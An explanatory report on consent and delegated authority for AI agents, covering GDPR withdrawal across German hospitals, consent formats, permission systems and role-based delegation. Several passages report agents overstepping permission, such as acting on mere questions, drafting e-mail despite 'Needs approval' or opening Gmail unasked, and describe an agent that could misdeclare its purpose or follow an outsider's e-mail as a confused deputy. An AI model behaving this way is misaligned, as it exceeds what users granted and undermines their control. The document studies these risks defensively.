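Under the GDPR, people may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Handling withdrawal takes one line in consent_ok, but a real institution has to notify every system that relies on the earlier consent.

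Hampf and colleagues describe a research platform that collected data from 34 German university hospitals. A patient's consent was valid only at the hospital that obtained it, but under a decision of September 2021 a withdrawal at one hospital applied at all of them. Processing a withdrawal took six steps. The hospital telephoned a central office that could link a patient's records across hospitals, and the office told the others to stop sending data. The central repository erased the patient's data and told the office, which asked the hospitals to erase their copies and then deleted its own linking information. People did all this by hand, mostly by telephone and e-mail. Hampf and colleagues warn that researchers could still receive a patient's data after a withdrawal, though they don't report how often this happened.

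Hampf and colleagues propose a central consent registry, which would check for valid consent before each transfer and coordinate withdrawals automatically. As of May 2026, nobody had built it. Even with the registry, the hospital that first hears from the patient would still have to pass the message on, and they acknowledge that this could be a single point of failure.

The clinic has the same weak point. A patient might withdraw consent by replying to an old appointment reminder, and the reply might go to a folder that nobody reads. Renzo uses a similar example against the idea that consent takes effect only once the other person has understood it, because a spam filter could then stop someone from giving permission. A missed withdrawal is more serious, since the clinic keeps sending her results.

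An agent that handles the clinic's correspondence may be the first to read an e-mail that looks like a withdrawal of consent. It should be able to suspend the grant immediately and then ask a person to confirm. It should not be able to create a grant in the same way, because a mistaken suspension only delays a message until somebody corrects it, whereas a mistaken grant lets the agent send information that the clinic cannot take back.

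Withdrawing consent stops future messages and may oblige the clinic to erase copies it still holds. Under the GDPR, it does not make earlier sharing unlawful, and a cardiologist who has already read the file will still know what she read. The clinic can tell her that the patient has withdrawn consent and ask her to delete the file, but only if it has a record of who received what under which grant of consent. An agent can easily keep this record if the clinic sets it up before the first message is sent.

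### Formats for writing consent down

Several standards define ways to store consent that different systems can read. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is the most general of them. An ODRL policy contains permissions, prohibitions and duties, which define what a party may, may not or must do with an asset. Constraints narrow a rule by comparing a named quantity with a value, as in "purpose equals treatment". The clinic could write most of consent_ok this way.

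The meaning of a constraint is less certain. *Towards ODRL 3.0*, by Termont, Slabbinck and colleagues, gives the example of a band that doesn't want people to download its songs in the United States. The policy's writer can attach the constraint "spatial equals US" to the action, the people or the whole rule, but the standard doesn't say exactly what any of these would mean. The constraint could refer to where the listener's device is, where the server is or the listener's citizenship. ODRL 2.2 defines such terms in a few sentences of ordinary English and has no formal semantics, so two programs can read the same policy and reach different decisions. A clinic would have the same problem if a patient agreed to share her results "within Germany" and a German doctor read them by e-mail on holiday in Spain.

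The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) provides standard terms, such as those for purposes and kinds of data, for use in rules written in other languages. Its terms for the status of a consent include "refused", "withdrawn" and "expired", which match three rows of the clinic's table. Hampf and colleagues suggest combining DPV with ODRL.

Hospitals commonly exchange records in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which has a standard record for consent. *A FHIR has been lit on gICS* (Bialke, Geidel and colleagues, 2022) describes adapting consent-management software to supply these records to the German university hospitals. Each record lists policies, such as permission to use medical data for research, and marks each one "permit" or "deny". In the German consent form, permission to collect new data lasts five years and the consent as a whole lasts thirty. The software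 works out the current status whenever another system queries it, so an expired permission stops applying without anyone deleting it.

The eFLINT rules differ from all of these because they also contain the legal reasoning. A person's consent is a fact with three parts, namely the person, the organisation that decides how the data will be used (the "controller") and the purpose. If a controller C claims consent as its legal basis for using a dataset D for a purpose P, the rules accept the claim when P is specific enough and

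∀S (subject-of(S, D) → consent-given(S, C, P) ∧ has-been-informed(S, C, P))

The rule requires that every person S whom the data identifies has consented to that purpose and been told about it. If a patient's file included her sister's genetic test, the clinic would also need to have told the sister and obtained her consent.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues illustrate the rules with a delivery company that wants to print personalised offers for a customer called Bob. If Bob consents to "marketing", then under the rules he has also consented to personalised offers, because they are a kind of marketing. But this consent does not permit the company to print them, because the privacy experts have not accepted "marketing" as specific enough for people to know what they are agreeing to. If the company asks Bob directly about personalised offers and he agrees, it may print them.

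The formula lets a dataset pass if nobody has listed the people it identifies, because it is then trivially true that everyone on the list has consented. Van Binsbergen and colleagues guard against this kind of mistake elsewhere. Before a company can reuse data for a new purpose on an existing legal basis, somebody has to state that the two purposes are compatible, so the company can't reuse the data if everyone forgets the assessment. The clinic could take the same precaution by rejecting any attachment that has no patient listed.

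Under IEEE 7012, also known as MyTerms, the individual, rather than the website, proposes the terms. Curtis (2026) drafts a protocol for doing this in software in *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)*. A person picks acceptable agreements from a public list, ranging from one that allows only delivery of the service to one that also allows analytics, tracking, profiling and sharing with third parties. The person's software, which may be an AI agent, compares these agreements with what a website requires and supports. If one matches, the person signs it and both sides keep a copy that lists permitted and prohibited purposes.

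In one row of Curtis's table of outcomes, a person accepts both the strictest agreement and the next strictest, and the website supports both but requires only the strictest. The person then signs the looser agreement. People who tick every agreement they find acceptable therefore give away more than the website needs.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a related rule in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The rule would require websites to accept consent and refusals that a person's software sends in machine-readable form.

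| Format | How it represents consent | What the clinic would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| ODRL | A permission for a party to act on an asset, with constraints | An exact meaning for each constraint |
| DPV | Standard terms for purposes, data and the status of a consent | The rules that use the terms |
| FHIR consent record | "Permit" or "deny" for each policy, with a period | A statement of which policies include others |
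| eFLINT rules for the GDPR | A fact about a person, a controller and a purpose | The recipient and the end date |
| IEEE 7012, as Curtis drafts it | A signed standard agreement that lists purposes | Named recipients and an end date |

Making a format more expressive can make it harder to use. *Getting your DUCs in a row* (Jeanson, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a format for conditions on the use of biomedical data. Its designers considered letting people join conditions with "and" and "or", but left this out because it confused the people who tried it and let them write the same policy in several ways. They also think it is unrealistic to expect machines to interpret conditions perfectly without supervision. The best evidence that a program can apply people's consent comes from a system with a much smaller vocabulary.

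### Fifty-one requests for genetic data

People who give samples for genetic research sign consent forms that limit how later studies may use their data. When a scientist asks for the data, a data access committee compares the request with the forms. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues (2021) report in *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* that committees interpret a ban on "commercial use" differently. Some take it to exclude companies, while others take it to exclude commercial purposes, whoever pursues them.

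The Data Use Ontology is an attempt to fix such meanings in advance, using 25 terms of two types. Permissions name a kind of research, and modifiers add requirements or limits, such as allowing only genetic studies. The permissions form a hierarchy, with disease-specific research as a kind of health research, which is a kind of general research. Lawson and colleagues count more than 200,000 datasets that carry these terms, although 203,900 come from a Japanese network of biobanks that counts each sample as a dataset.

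The Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts, uses the ontology in its Data Use Oversight System (DUOS). Someone labels each dataset with the terms that fit its consent forms, and scientists label their own requests. A request matches if its purpose is the same as the dataset's permission or falls under it, and if it also meets the modifiers. If the donors agreed to health research, a melanoma study matches because it is a kind of health research, but a study of human ancestry doesn't. If the donors agreed only to diabetes research, the melanoma study doesn't match.

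Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) report in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* that the program reached the same decision as the human committees on all 51 requests compared. Some of these researchers work at the Broad Institute, which built the system.

A program with a perfect score on 51 cases could still make a fair number of errors. If it disagreed with committees on 5.7% of all requests, it would still match them on 51 in a row about one time in twenty. The score would also be more impressive if the committees had refused many of the requests, because a program that approved everything would do well against committees that rarely refuse. Rahimzadeh and colleagues don't give the number of refusals. Agreement with a committee also doesn't show that the donors would approve, especially when committees disagree among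 themselves.

More importantly for the clinic, people had done the hardest part before the program started: they had read the consent forms and research plans and chosen a term for each. The program then only had to check whether one category lies inside another, which is easy for a computer. Lawson and colleagues report that the ontology covers about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets they examined, so a few consent terms have no matching label. The Broad Institute used the program to advise its committees, which kept the final decision. The committees also have to judge whether the scientist is qualified and whether the project has ethical approval, which the program can't determine by comparing categories.

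### When the broadest yes counts as no

The German hospitals' consent records use a similar set of categories, in which some codes stand for single permissions and others for a whole group of permissions. The rules required hospitals to enter the group code and every code in the group. Rosenau, Behrend and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement*, examined data at 20 hospitals and found that staff tended to enter only the broadest code. They seem to have assumed that it included the rest.

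A person would assume so too, but the search program looked for exact codes. If a researcher searched for patients who had given one of the narrower permissions, the program left out those whose records showed only the broad one, even though they had agreed to take part. Nobody's privacy suffered. Rosenau and colleagues don't say how many hospitals or patients this affected.

DUOS avoids this error because its ontology contains the hierarchy in a form the program can use. Rosenau and colleagues suggest doing the same for the German codes by stating which codes are part of broader ones. The search tool would then have to look for the broader codes as well.

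The hierarchy must also be correct. If a clinic's form offers "all my doctors" as well as named doctors, the register needs a rule that "all my doctors" includes the cardiologist. Without that rule, the agent will block messages for the patients who gave the broadest consent. Somebody must also decide whether "all my doctors" includes the company doctor who examines the patient for her employer. A program will apply either answer consistently, but the patient may not have considered the question when she ticked the box.

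## How do people give an AI agent permission in practice?

The clinic can ask a patient about one kind of message to one kind of recipient, but people usually give an AI agent a goal and let it pick the steps. Suppose a manager tells an agent to find out why sales fell in March. The agent might query the sales database, read the sales team's e-mail, copy customer records into an analysis service, and write to a regional director for comment. She clearly agreed to some searching, but her instruction doesn't settle whether she agreed to the rest.

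Some agents even treat a question as an order. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real programming sessions using only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code was slow, without requesting any changes. Of the three models they tested, Kimi K3 acted anyway about twice as often as the next-highest model.

The order of the steps also matters, because an agent can't always undo the early ones. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table, and moves on to another, though the first restaurant still has the address. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026), an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete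 bank history. A security check stops the process, which protects the data, but the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth handing over the bank history.

One remedy is to split the request into separate authorisations, as *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes. Given the instruction "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the system issues one authorisation for reading and summarising, and a second for deletion only after the user has picked a record and confirmed. Authorisation can come only from the user's own message, not from text in a retrieved document. Under this scheme, the manager's request would cover reading the sales figures but not writing to the director.

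Someone still has to approve the agent's individual actions. The system can ask the user about each step, but this interrupts her constantly. It can let her approve a class of actions in advance, but then she decides before seeing the specific cases. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of an agent that may read customer records and write to a marketing platform, though nobody explicitly agreed to let it move the customers' data from one to the other. Software can also infer what the user would approve instead of asking her, which avoids the interruptions.

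### Twenty-one proposals and five products

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let permissions differ from user to user. It classifies each system by how the user states a permission, how the system turns it into an internal policy, and how the system enforces that policy. Some systems use more than one method for the same step and are listed under each.

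| Stage | Methods, with the number of systems |
|---|---|
| Stating the permission | Ordinary language (6), a fixed list of options (5), security labels such as "private" (3), structured rules (2), program code (1), no way to state one (5) |
| Deriving the policy | Uses the user's choice as it stands (9), a model predicts it from the request or context (7), a model translates the user's statement (4), a fixed procedure translates it (2), no derivation (1) |
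| Enforcing the policy | Ordinary code (12), a model judges each action (3), a model writes new checking code for each request (3), the user decides (3), a model writes the code once from the policy (1), the tool's own checks (1), nothing but the agent's compliance (1) |

Twelve of the systems keep the user's effort low, eleven state their policies formally, and twelve enforce them deterministically, meaning that no language model judges whether an action complies. Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully achieves all three, but their lists place one system, FORGE, under every heading. Its users write in ordinary language, a model translates this into a formal policy, and ordinary code enforces it. If the model mistranslates the user's words, the code will enforce the mistake.

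Withdrawing permission gets less attention. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow this only between sessions.

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. All but ChatGPT's agent mode asked the user to approve actions at least sometimes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked every time an action needed permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

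Claude's chatbot offered three permission settings, "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". It created an e-mail draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's developer, in July. They also found that old Claude Cowork sessions kept their access to a folder, and that users could revoke that access only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

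The products have since moved towards automatic review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used auto mode by default since 14 August. In October the company announced the same change for most Claude apps. In this mode, a classifier allows actions it rates safe and blocks those it rates risky, though users can switch back to approving actions themselves. Constant prompting is therefore less of a problem for Claude's users than it was in June, but they depend more on a classifier whose reasoning they can't easily inspect.

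### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people approve too readily. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. The company therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The vendor replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

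Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own files, so the gap may be smaller in real work. But programmers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

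*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people blocked fewer of an agent's excessive actions when they set rules in advance than when they reviewed actions as they came up. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, and a second reviewed only those that a model had flagged. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The first group blocked 60% of the excessive actions, the second 54% and the third 40%.

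The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, its members approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. People may relax once they have set up rules, even if those rules only postpone the decisions, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Yan recruited some of the third group separately instead of assigning them at random, and the difference between the third and second groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Approving an action outside the task is also not always a mistake, because the user may welcome it. Someone who never asked for $12 travel insurance, for example, might be glad of the offer.

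People also give agents data that a task doesn't need. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), about 200 people decided which data an imaginary assistant could share with tools. All but 3% shared something unnecessary at least once. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed an item, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive items, and withheld social security numbers in nearly half the cases where the tool needed them.

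### Can software infer permission?

Wu and colleagues argue that agents need too much data for anyone to approve each item. They also found that people make fairly consistent choices within an area such as entertainment, and that their choices resemble other people's. So they built a program that predicts a user's decision from her earlier decisions and those of similar users. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when limited to its more confident predictions. Without any record of the user's own decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time.

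Anthropic's classifier mainly looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, although it also checks whether actions fit the user's request. A safe action can still be one the user wouldn't have agreed to, such as reading a colleague's email to explain a fall in sales. Catching 89% of dangerous commands is therefore good evidence that the classifier protects against harm, but little evidence that the user permitted what the agent did.

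The main objection to inferred permission is that predicting that a user would consent doesn't establish that she has. If consent is an act, she hasn't performed it, and if it is a state of mind, she may never have thought about the matter. Even if an agent could predict perfectly that a patient would say yes, she would still belong in the "never asked" row of the clinic's table.

Bhatia and Neuman add that nobody can fully check such a forecast. A system can confirm afterwards that an agent stayed within its budget, but it can't observe what the user had in mind, and the user's later feedback partly measures what she will tolerate. They want systems to report a definite result for the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of whether the action matches the user's intent. An agent should need a higher estimate to take actions that are harder to reverse. But setting the threshold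 too high brings back the constant prompts, and there is no objective record of intent to base it on.

Past approvals are also poor training data. A program trained on Claude Code's permission prompts could match users' decisions 97% of the time by approving everything, including every dangerous command that a tired user had approved. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference.

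Inference is easier to defend when the user has knowingly agreed to it. If a user tells an assistant to use its judgement on purchases under £50, her instruction gives the permission and sets its limits, and predicting her tastes only helps the assistant use that permission well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that users can't foresee every use of an assistant when they first start it, so they would need chances to revise such an instruction. A default setting is weaker evidence of agreement, because many people never open the settings. No such agreement covered the Claude chatbot's e-mail draft, because the user had selected "Needs approval".

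Software can also infer what access a task needs and propose it to the user. In Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026), a user can write that an agent may see her calendar for July, or the system can infer the permission from her request. Either way, she can review and edit it before it takes effect. People may give such proposals more attention than a stream of single prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, though they may reject many plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

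### People who never used the agent

A user can't consent on behalf of everyone whose information is in her mailbox. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both let their e-mail provider analyse their messages for marketing. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a great deal about Carol, who hasn't consented.

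Asking each person for consent quickly becomes unmanageable. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a program that imitates one person using that person's message archive, which involves 2,949 other people. None of them had explicitly consented, and if the project relied on consent under the GDPR rules in the previous section, it would need consent from each of them. Its developers removed other people's names, but this can make the program worse at recalling useful information. They propose that messaging platforms handle consent, because a platform can notify the other person in a conversation, respect a refusal and cut off access later.

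Asking for consent is more practical when an action singles out a few people. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), an agent must also get the friends' consent before posting a photograph of its user with them. For a mailbox, limiting use may work better than requiring everyone's consent. The assessment of the EU proposal recommends a law that would prohibit analysis based on a user's consent from harming the rights of other people mentioned in the messages. A provider could follow that law without contacting Carol, for instance by not building a profile of her.

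*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that agents ask the user for separate confirmation before sending messages or making transactions that materially affect third parties. This gives the user a chance to consider the third parties, but she still makes the decision without needing their consent. Jenkins and colleagues leave open whose consent should count when an agent affects bystanders, and suggest that groups may need ways to negotiate consent.

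### When an agent accepts the terms

Services also set their own conditions, so a shop may object to an agent using a customer's account even if the customer has agreed to it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, alleging that its Comet agent had improperly accessed customers' accounts and disguised automated browsing as human activity. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, cites the case as a sign that people are already handing decisions to agents.

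If the service admits the agent, the agent may have to accept the service's terms. Kadaboina (2026) notes in *Anumati* that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American law, a contract made by an electronic agent can bind the agent's principal even if she doesn't know about it. Kadaboina once built a system that recorded exactly which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. Half the customers spent less than four seconds on the page. The records proved that customers had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood them or later kept to them.

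Kadaboina therefore proposes three kinds of record to show that an agent not only accepts a service's terms but also follows them. The service publishes its terms as a list of clauses, each a permission, a prohibition or an obligation. The agent then files a consent record that states, for each clause, whether the agent understands it and whether the agent disputes it. The service blocks any function governed by a disputed clause and leaves the others available. Before each call, the agent files an adherence record that cites the relevant clause, gives a decision (permit, deny or escalate) and explains it. The agent must consent again if the service issues a new version of the terms or if the agent's model or tools change.

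In a demonstration, a marketing agent used a data-analysis service whose terms banned combining customers' data for behavioural profiling. The agent's software refused a call when the agent declared this purpose and allowed one when it declared statistical analysis. This shows that the mechanism can run on existing agent protocols. But the agent declares its own purpose, so the software would also have allowed the call if the agent had declared statistical analysis and then built profiles.

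Kadaboina acknowledges that a dishonest agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then break it, though the false record might help to establish bad faith. Even an honest agent can't prove in advance that it will comply with some terms. If it must delete the data after the session, a record filed before the call shows only that it had read the clause.

The records also don't show that the principal wanted the agent to accept the terms. If the clinic's agent signs up for a translation service that keeps every document it receives, the agent can cite each clause correctly and still commit the clinic to something its director would have refused. The clinic needs a rule about which terms the agent may accept on its own. For any others, the agent should use the "escalate" option and ask someone with the authority to decide.

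## How can authority that comes from a role be written down and passed on?

The clinic's director is allowed to accept a translation service's terms but a receptionist is not, because they hold different positions. Organisations usually attach authority to a position so that the authority remains when the person holding the position changes. Computer systems have used a similar approach, called role-based access control (RBAC), since the 1990s.

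### Users, roles and permissions

RBAC starts with a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P. A permission is an operation on a kind of object, such as approving orders. The user assignment UA ⊆ U × R lists who holds which role, and the permission assignment PA ⊆ P × R lists what each role may do. Users get permissions only through roles. A role hierarchy, written ≥, lets a senior role inherit from a junior one: if r ≥ r′, everyone with role r also has the permissions of r′. A user u therefore has the permissions

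perms(u) = {p ∈ P : (u, r) ∈ UA, r ≥ r′ and (p, r′) ∈ PA for some r, r′ ∈ R}

Suppose a small company organises its purchasing like this:

| Role | Held by | Permission assigned to the role |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Ben | Create orders |
| Purchasing manager (≥ buyer) | Amina | Approve orders |
| Cashier | Chloe | Pay invoices |

Amina can create orders as well as approve them, because her role inherits from the buyer role. When Ben leaves, an administrator replaces one pair in UA and doesn't change the permissions.

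RBAC also supports separation of duties, which keeps one person from controlling every step of a sensitive process. A static constraint consists of a set of roles and a number n, and forbids anyone from holding n or more roles from the set. The company uses ({purchasing manager, cashier}, 2), so nobody can both approve an order and pay for it. A dynamic constraint lets a person hold both roles but not activate them in the same session. Amina could also have an agent work in a session with only the buyer role active, so that it could create orders but not approve them.

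The company's constraint still lets Amina create an order and approve it herself. Adding a constraint between the buyer and purchasing manager roles would not help, because every manager inherits the buyer role, so nobody could be a manager. The company wants to stop people from approving their own orders, and that depends on who created each order.

Attribute-based access control can express this. It decides from attributes of the user, the object, the action and the surroundings, such as the time of day:

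```
permit approve(user, order) if
    user.role = purchasing_manager
    and order.amount <= user.limit
    and order.department = user.department
    and order.creator != user
```

If Amina works in the laboratory and her limit is £10,000, she can approve Ben's £3,000 order for a laboratory centrifuge. She can't approve his £12,000 order, or any order of her own. With roles alone, a company with 40 departments and five spending limits would need 200 purchasing manager roles, one for each combination of department and limit, and it still couldn't express the rule that people can't approve their own orders.

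The extra precision makes access harder to audit and maintain. Under RBAC, an auditor can find out who can approve a given order by reading two lists, but with attributes the auditor has to evaluate the rule for every user. Somebody also has to keep each attribute correct. Many organisations therefore keep roles and use them as one attribute among several, as this rule does.

### What a list of permissions leaves out

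A purchasing manager also has duties, such as checking that suppliers deliver what the company ordered, but neither model includes them. If Amina hands her ordering to an agent, the administrator can copy her permissions to the agent, and people might not notice that the checking has stopped.

A role can also carry normative powers. In *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996), Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot analyse these powers through "counts as" rules and distinguish them from permission and practical ability.

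Suppose the board forbids Amina to sign contracts above £10,000, and she signs one for £15,000 with a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. In many legal systems, the supplier can hold the company to the contract if it reasonably relied on her position. Amina had the power to bind the company but not the permission to use it. Someone can also have permission without the power. A director might tell Ben to go ahead and sign a lease, but if only directors can sign leases for the company, Ben's signature doesn't create one.

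A run-time check can mostly ignore the difference between power and permission, since an agent should act only when it has both. It matters once something has gone wrong. If the accounts department assumes that every forbidden order is void, the company may ignore a £15,000 bill that it has to pay. The log should therefore record separately whether an order binds the company and whether placing it broke a rule.

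### Delegating to an agent

Delegation passes some of a person's authority to another person or an agent, usually with limits. Delegating particular permissions to Amina's agent is safer than having an administrator assign it her whole role. The agent may need only one permission, but the role would give it all of them, including the inherited ones. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "a subject of authority, not a source of it", meaning that its permission to do something comes from a person or organisation that could have done the same thing.

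A rule written for people can fail when they delegate to agents. Suppose Amina's agent creates an order under its own name, and Amina approves it. The condition `order.creator != user` is true, so the rule permits the approval, even though Amina has in effect approved her own order. The rule has to compare the approver with the person the agent was acting for.

Like the manager's request about the fall in sales, an instruction to an agent can leave it unclear how much authority somebody has delegated. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, contrasts such instructions with clicking a button or submitting a form, which is a clear grant of authority that an auditor can check later.

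### The intersection rule

An agent's effective authority E should be the intersection of what its principal holds (H), what the principal has delegated (D) and what the task needs (T):

E = H ∩ D ∩ T

Under a closely related rule in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), each step that passes authority on must narrow the set of permitted actions.

Suppose the head of a laboratory asks an agent to replace a broken printer.

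| | She holds | She has delegated | The task needs | The agent may use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per purchase | £10,000 | £2,000 | £600 | £600 |
| Suppliers | Any | The approved list | Printer dealers | Printer dealers on the approved list |
| Period | While she has the job | Until 31 December | Until Friday | Until Friday |

For amounts, the intersection is the smallest number, here min(10,000, 2,000, 600) = 600. If the company cuts her own limit to £500 on Wednesday, the agent's limit also drops to £500, even though nobody has edited the delegation. This works only if the system looks up her limit at the time of purchase. A system that copied £2,000 into the agent's settings last month would miss the change.

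T is the hardest of the three sets to determine because an agent picks its steps as it goes. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a program should have only the access its job requires. South says that approving a flexible agent's access in advance conflicts with this principle. If the user allows only what she can foresee, the agent gets stuck, and if she allows everything it might need, T hardly limits it. A person, or a component that the agent can't influence, has to set T, because if the agent stated its own needs, a mistaken or manipulated agent could declare that the printer costs £2,000.

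### Many small purchases

A limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. An agent that may spend £600 at a time could spend £6,000 in ten purchases and never break the rule. A fuller version adds a budget, an expiry date, revocation and a limit on how often others may pass the authority on:

```
permit pay(x, now) if
    x <= min(held, delegated, needed)
    and spent + reserved + x <= budget
    and now < expiry
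    and nobody entitled to do so has revoked the delegation
    and hops <= max_hops
```

With a monthly budget of £2,000, the agent can make three purchases of £550, which come to £1,650. The system refuses a fourth because it would bring the total to £2,200.

The word "reserved" is there because two requests can read the same balance at the same moment, a problem that Blackburn and colleagues point out. Suppose the agent has spent £1,100 and has £900 left, and two copies of it each ask for £550. If both requests are checked against the £900, both pass and the agent overspends by £200. If the system instead sets £550 aside before it approves the first request, only £350 is left for the second, which fails.

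Budgets also show why it isn't enough to require that each delegation grant no more authority than the one before. An agent with £2,000 could start three sub-agents and give each of them £2,000. None of them has more authority than the agent that started it, but together they can spend £6,000. The agent must either divide the budget among them or count all their spending against one running total.

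Each time someone passes the authority on counts as one hop. If max_hops is 1, the laboratory head can delegate to her agent, but the agent cannot delegate to another. This limit is crude, since a long chain of careful agents may be safer than a single careless agent, but it keeps the chain short enough for a person to reconstruct afterwards.

Revoking an agent's authority takes effect only once systems check for the revocation. Checking the current status before every payment takes time, so Blackburn and colleagues let low-risk payments rely on a recent copy of the status and require a live check for high-risk ones. A revoked agent might therefore still make a few small payments.

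### When the agent may do what its user may not

An agent sometimes properly holds authority that its user lacks. Suppose a company sets up an agent to tell staff the average pay for their grade, and lets it read everyone's salary to do so. Ben asks for the average. He isn't allowed to see his colleagues' salaries, so if the system limits the agent to permissions that it and Ben both have, the agent can't read the data it needs to answer him.

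The intersection rule still works if the system identifies the right principal for each action. The agent reads the salaries on the company's authority, so Ben needs only permission to receive an average. South notes that an agent can switch between acting on its own behalf and for a user, so the log needs to show whose authority each step relied on.

The permission to receive an average also needs limits. If Ben's grade has two members and the average is £45,000, he can subtract his own £40,000 from the £90,000 total and learn that his colleague earns £50,000. A minimum group size would stop this, but Ben could still compare the averages of two large groups that differ by one person and work out that person's salary. The permission therefore also needs a limit that applies across many questions, much like the budget.

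### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its wide permissions at the request of someone who lacks them. The name comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a directory that also held the company's billing file. A user who could not write to the billing file asked the compiler to save some output under that file's name. The compiler did have permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

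The clinic's agent could become a confused deputy in the same way, because it needs access to every patient's results. A receptionist might ask it to forward a neighbour's blood test. An outsider might e-mail the clinic, claim to be writing on behalf of a cardiologist, and ask for a patient's results to be sent to a new address. Both requests would pass a check that tests only whether the agent may read and send the file.

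Language models make this harder to prevent. Hardy's compiler received the file name as a separate input, so a programmer could have added a test for it. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the outsider's e-mail together as text, and may follow either. The safest remedy is outside the model. The system attaches the requester's authority to each request, and the run-time check uses that authority whenever the agent acts for the requester. An e-mail from an unknown address then carries no authority, however official it looks.

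This remedy is harder to apply when an agent serves a whole team. If a personnel director asks an agent a question in a shared chat channel, the director may be entitled to the answer while the trainees who read the channel are not. The check would have to cover everyone who will see the reply. According to South, no widely used protocol supported such agents in October 2025.

### A definition of authority_ok

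The clinic's norm requires that a clinician responsible for the patient has asked for the results to go out. The condition can now become:

```
authority_ok(message, now) if there is a request r such that
    r comes from an authenticated person p
    and p holds a clinical role
    and p is responsible for message.patient at time now
    and r covers message.action, message.recipient
        and message.attachment
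    and the clinic's delegation to the agent covers the message
        and is in force at time now
    and nobody entitled to do so has cancelled r
```

"Authenticated" means the system has verified who p is, for instance by a login. A name at the bottom of an e-mail isn't enough, so the outsider fails this condition. The receptionist fails the next line. The rest follows the intersection rule: the clinician must have the authority, the clinic must have delegated this kind of message to the agent, and the request must call for this particular message.

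A role shows that somebody is a doctor, but not which patients they are responsible for, which changes with the rota. The clinic could define responsibility as "appears on the rota for this patient today", but the agent would then refuse a doctor who has taken over for a colleague at lunch without telling anyone. If the agent instead accepted any clinician who had opened the patient's file in the past year, it would also accept doctors who handed the patient over months ago.

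Whether a request is allowed also depends on when the agent checks who is responsible for the patient. Suppose Dr Lee asks on Monday for results to go to a cardiologist as soon as they arrive, hands the patient over to Dr Osei on Tuesday, and the results arrive on Wednesday. Under the definition, the agent checks responsibility on Wednesday, so it blocks the message. Checking on Monday would let the message through, along with any other standing request Dr Lee has left behind, even ones Dr Osei would have cancelled. The Wednesday check seems better if the agent also asks Dr Osei to confirm the request, because with the Monday check a forgotten request could run for months.

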